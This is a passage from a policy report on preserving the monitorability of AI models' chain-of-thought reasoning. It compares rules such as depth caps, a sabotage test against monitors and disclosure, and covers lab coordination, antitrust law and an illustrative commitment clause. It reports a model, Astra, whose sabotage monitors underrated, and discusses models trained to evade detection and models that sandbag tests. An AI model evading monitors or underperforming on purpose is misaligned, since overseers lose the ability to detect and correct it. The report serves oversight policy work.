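| Rule | Modest loop | Full latent reasoning | Ordinary transformer that needs less writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth cap | Allowed | Prohibited before training | Allowed |
| Hubinger's rule | Prohibited if sabotage escapes the monitor | Prohibited if sabotage escapes the monitor | Prohibited if sabotage escapes the monitor |
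| Both together | Prohibited if sabotage escapes the monitor | Prohibited before training | Prohibited if sabotage escapes the monitor |
| Disclosure only | Allowed, with any measured decline made public | Allowed, with any measured decline made public | Allowed, with any measured decline made public |

The last column may matter most in practice, because OpenAI has found that better text prediction alone increases what models can do without writing out their reasoning. A depth cap would not restrict a model that improved this way. But only the cap lets a laboratory reject the most dangerous design before paying to train it.

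The combined rule covers the most, but it could prohibit a latent-reasoning model that new interpretability tools had made easy to monitor. An exception for designs whose small prototypes pass the sabotage test would solve this. A fixed cap would also become outdated, since ordinary scaling could bring standard transformers up to it within a few years, so the promise needs a date for reviewing the cap.

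Disclosure rules are the easiest to adapt to new designs. Davies and Bearman specify what developers should report but let them choose the test, so that better tests can replace old ones and developers have less opportunity to game a fixed one. But a score from a new test may not be comparable with a threshold set under the old one, so a laboratory could run both tests on one model before switching. Disclosure may also be too weak by itself. Davies and Bearman note that Astra's results drew considerable scrutiny, including from US Senator Chris Van Hollen, and take OpenAI's decision to release the model anyway as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough.

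### Keeping rivals in the agreement

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, October 2025) describes the underlying difficulty as a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept monitorable architectures, but each may abandon them for fear that a rival will do so first and offer similar performance at lower cost.

They discuss three remedies: voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. The remedy needed depends on what they call the monitorability tax, the cost to a developer of preserving monitorability compared with the benefit to society. If the cost is low, companies may be able to coordinate voluntarily. If it is higher, a government could require advanced models to have a monitorable chain of thought, or refuse to buy models that lack one. If research would then move abroad,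 governments would need an international agreement that includes the United States and China.

Nobody knows how much efficiency laboratories would give up by forgoing latent reasoning. The three also asked an informal sample of technical safety researchers how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time AI reaches roughly human-level general ability. The median guess was ten times, but the guesses varied enormously. One of the three thought coordination would probably fail if the advantage were more than about three times.

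Published gains are much smaller so far. Small models that feed internal states forward have matched standard models trained on roughly 1.4 to 1.5 times as much text. This comparison covers training text, not overall efficiency, and larger models may gain more. But if the advantage is modest now and likely to grow, a promise will be easiest for laboratories to make early.

An early agreement could also backfire. If laboratories held off for a few years and then abandoned the agreement together, they could apply far more computing power to latent reasoning at once, and capabilities might jump dangerously. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend steps that make sense however large the tax turns out to be. Developers would refine monitorability tests and publish the results, governments would prepare ways to verify compliance, and outside researchers would look for ways to monitor and control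 the next generation of architectures in case current architectures do not last.

Laboratories outside an agreement put constant pressure on those inside it. ByteDance has already published research on passing internal states between tokens, and a promise among American companies would not bind it. An agreement could let signatories withdraw if a laboratory outside it gained a large advantage, but Anthropic's exception for close competitors shows how hard it is for people outside a company to judge whether such a condition has been met. A laboratory should at least have to publish its evidence and give notice before it withdraws. Laboratories outside the agreement may also have their own reasons to comply. Micah Carroll of OpenAI argues that nobody wants extremely capable models that can do severe harm undetected, so shared limits should be in everyone's interest.

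### What competition law allows

Rival companies cannot freely agree on how to build their products. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how American law would treat a joint pause in AI development. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. They could treat a formal pause the same way.

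An architecture limit is milder, because laboratories could keep developing and selling models. But competitors would still be agreeing not to use a technique that makes their products better or cheaper, and safety might not be a sufficient defence. Felstead cites a case in which an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the policy of the Sherman Act. Even a laboratory that eventually won could spend years in court, facing class actions, suits by state attorneys general and the threat of triple damages.

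The features that would make an agreement effective, such as verification and penalties, also help to prove that one exists. Felstead sees little risk when each company decides for itself. If each company instead signed a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement would be riskier than that but more defensible than a formal agreement. His remaining concern is that, in the pause scheme he examines, one company's failed test would also stop its competitors' work. A monitorability clause avoids this if a failure restricts only the laboratory whose model failed. A court might still infer an agreement if the laboratories had negotiated the wording together.

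Federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for views on new guidance in February 2026, according to the American Antitrust Institute's comments to the government (AAI, 2026). *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that new guidelines either protect certain safety agreements outright or presume that courts should weigh their benefits and harms. It also suggests a joint policy statement like the one the agencies issued in 2014 on sharing cybersecurity information. Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring, but he considers it the least likely in the near term.

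### An illustrative clause

The following clause combines a depth cap, an outcome rule and disclosure. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no laboratory has adopted it.

> 1. *Models covered.* The Company will apply this clause to every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier.
> 2. *Threshold before training.* The Company will not begin a full-scale training run if the model's opaque serial depth would exceed twice that of [a named open model], or if its agents would store or exchange unreadable internal states, unless a smaller prototype of the same design has passed the test in paragraph 3.
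> 3. *Threshold before use.* The Company will use a full-scale model outside testing only if the model passes this test. The Company must be 95% confident that the model, after training to evade detection, would complete fewer than 1% of the reviewer's sabotage tasks without triggering an urgent alert from the Company's working monitor. The monitor may raise false alarms on no more than 1% of normal runs. A missing or invalid result counts as a failure.
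> 4. *Evidence.* The Company will publish the model's depth, its test results and its capability without a chain of thought, alongside those of its predecessor.
> 5. *Reviewer.* An independent reviewer will choose the tasks, see the unredacted results and publish its conclusions without needing the Company's approval.
> 6. *Consequence.* If a model fails, the Company will stop using it within 24 hours, except to test or repair it, and will announce the failure within 14 days. The Company may resume use only when the reviewer confirms that the model has passed.
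> 7. *Changes.* The Company will give 90 days' public notice of any change to this clause. No change will apply to a model already in training.

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the reviewer would need about 300 independent attempts with no undetected success, or about 475 with one. The limit on false alarms stops the Company from passing with a monitor that flags everything. Paragraph 4 would let outsiders compare successive models and perhaps notice whether a new design was speeding up silent reasoning.

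Paragraph 2 would not have stopped Astra if the reference model had been as deep as GPT-4, since OpenAI's chief scientist put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Paragraph 3 might have stopped it, because only urgent alerts from the working monitor count under that paragraph, and the monitor sometimes rated Astra's sabotage as less than urgent.

The clause would still not cover a model that deliberately underperformed in other tests, for example to hide dangerous knowledge. A laboratory could extend paragraph 3 to cover this sandbagging, but judging by the evidence from Astra, it would probably fail to meet the new requirement immediately and have to stop using the model or find a better monitor.
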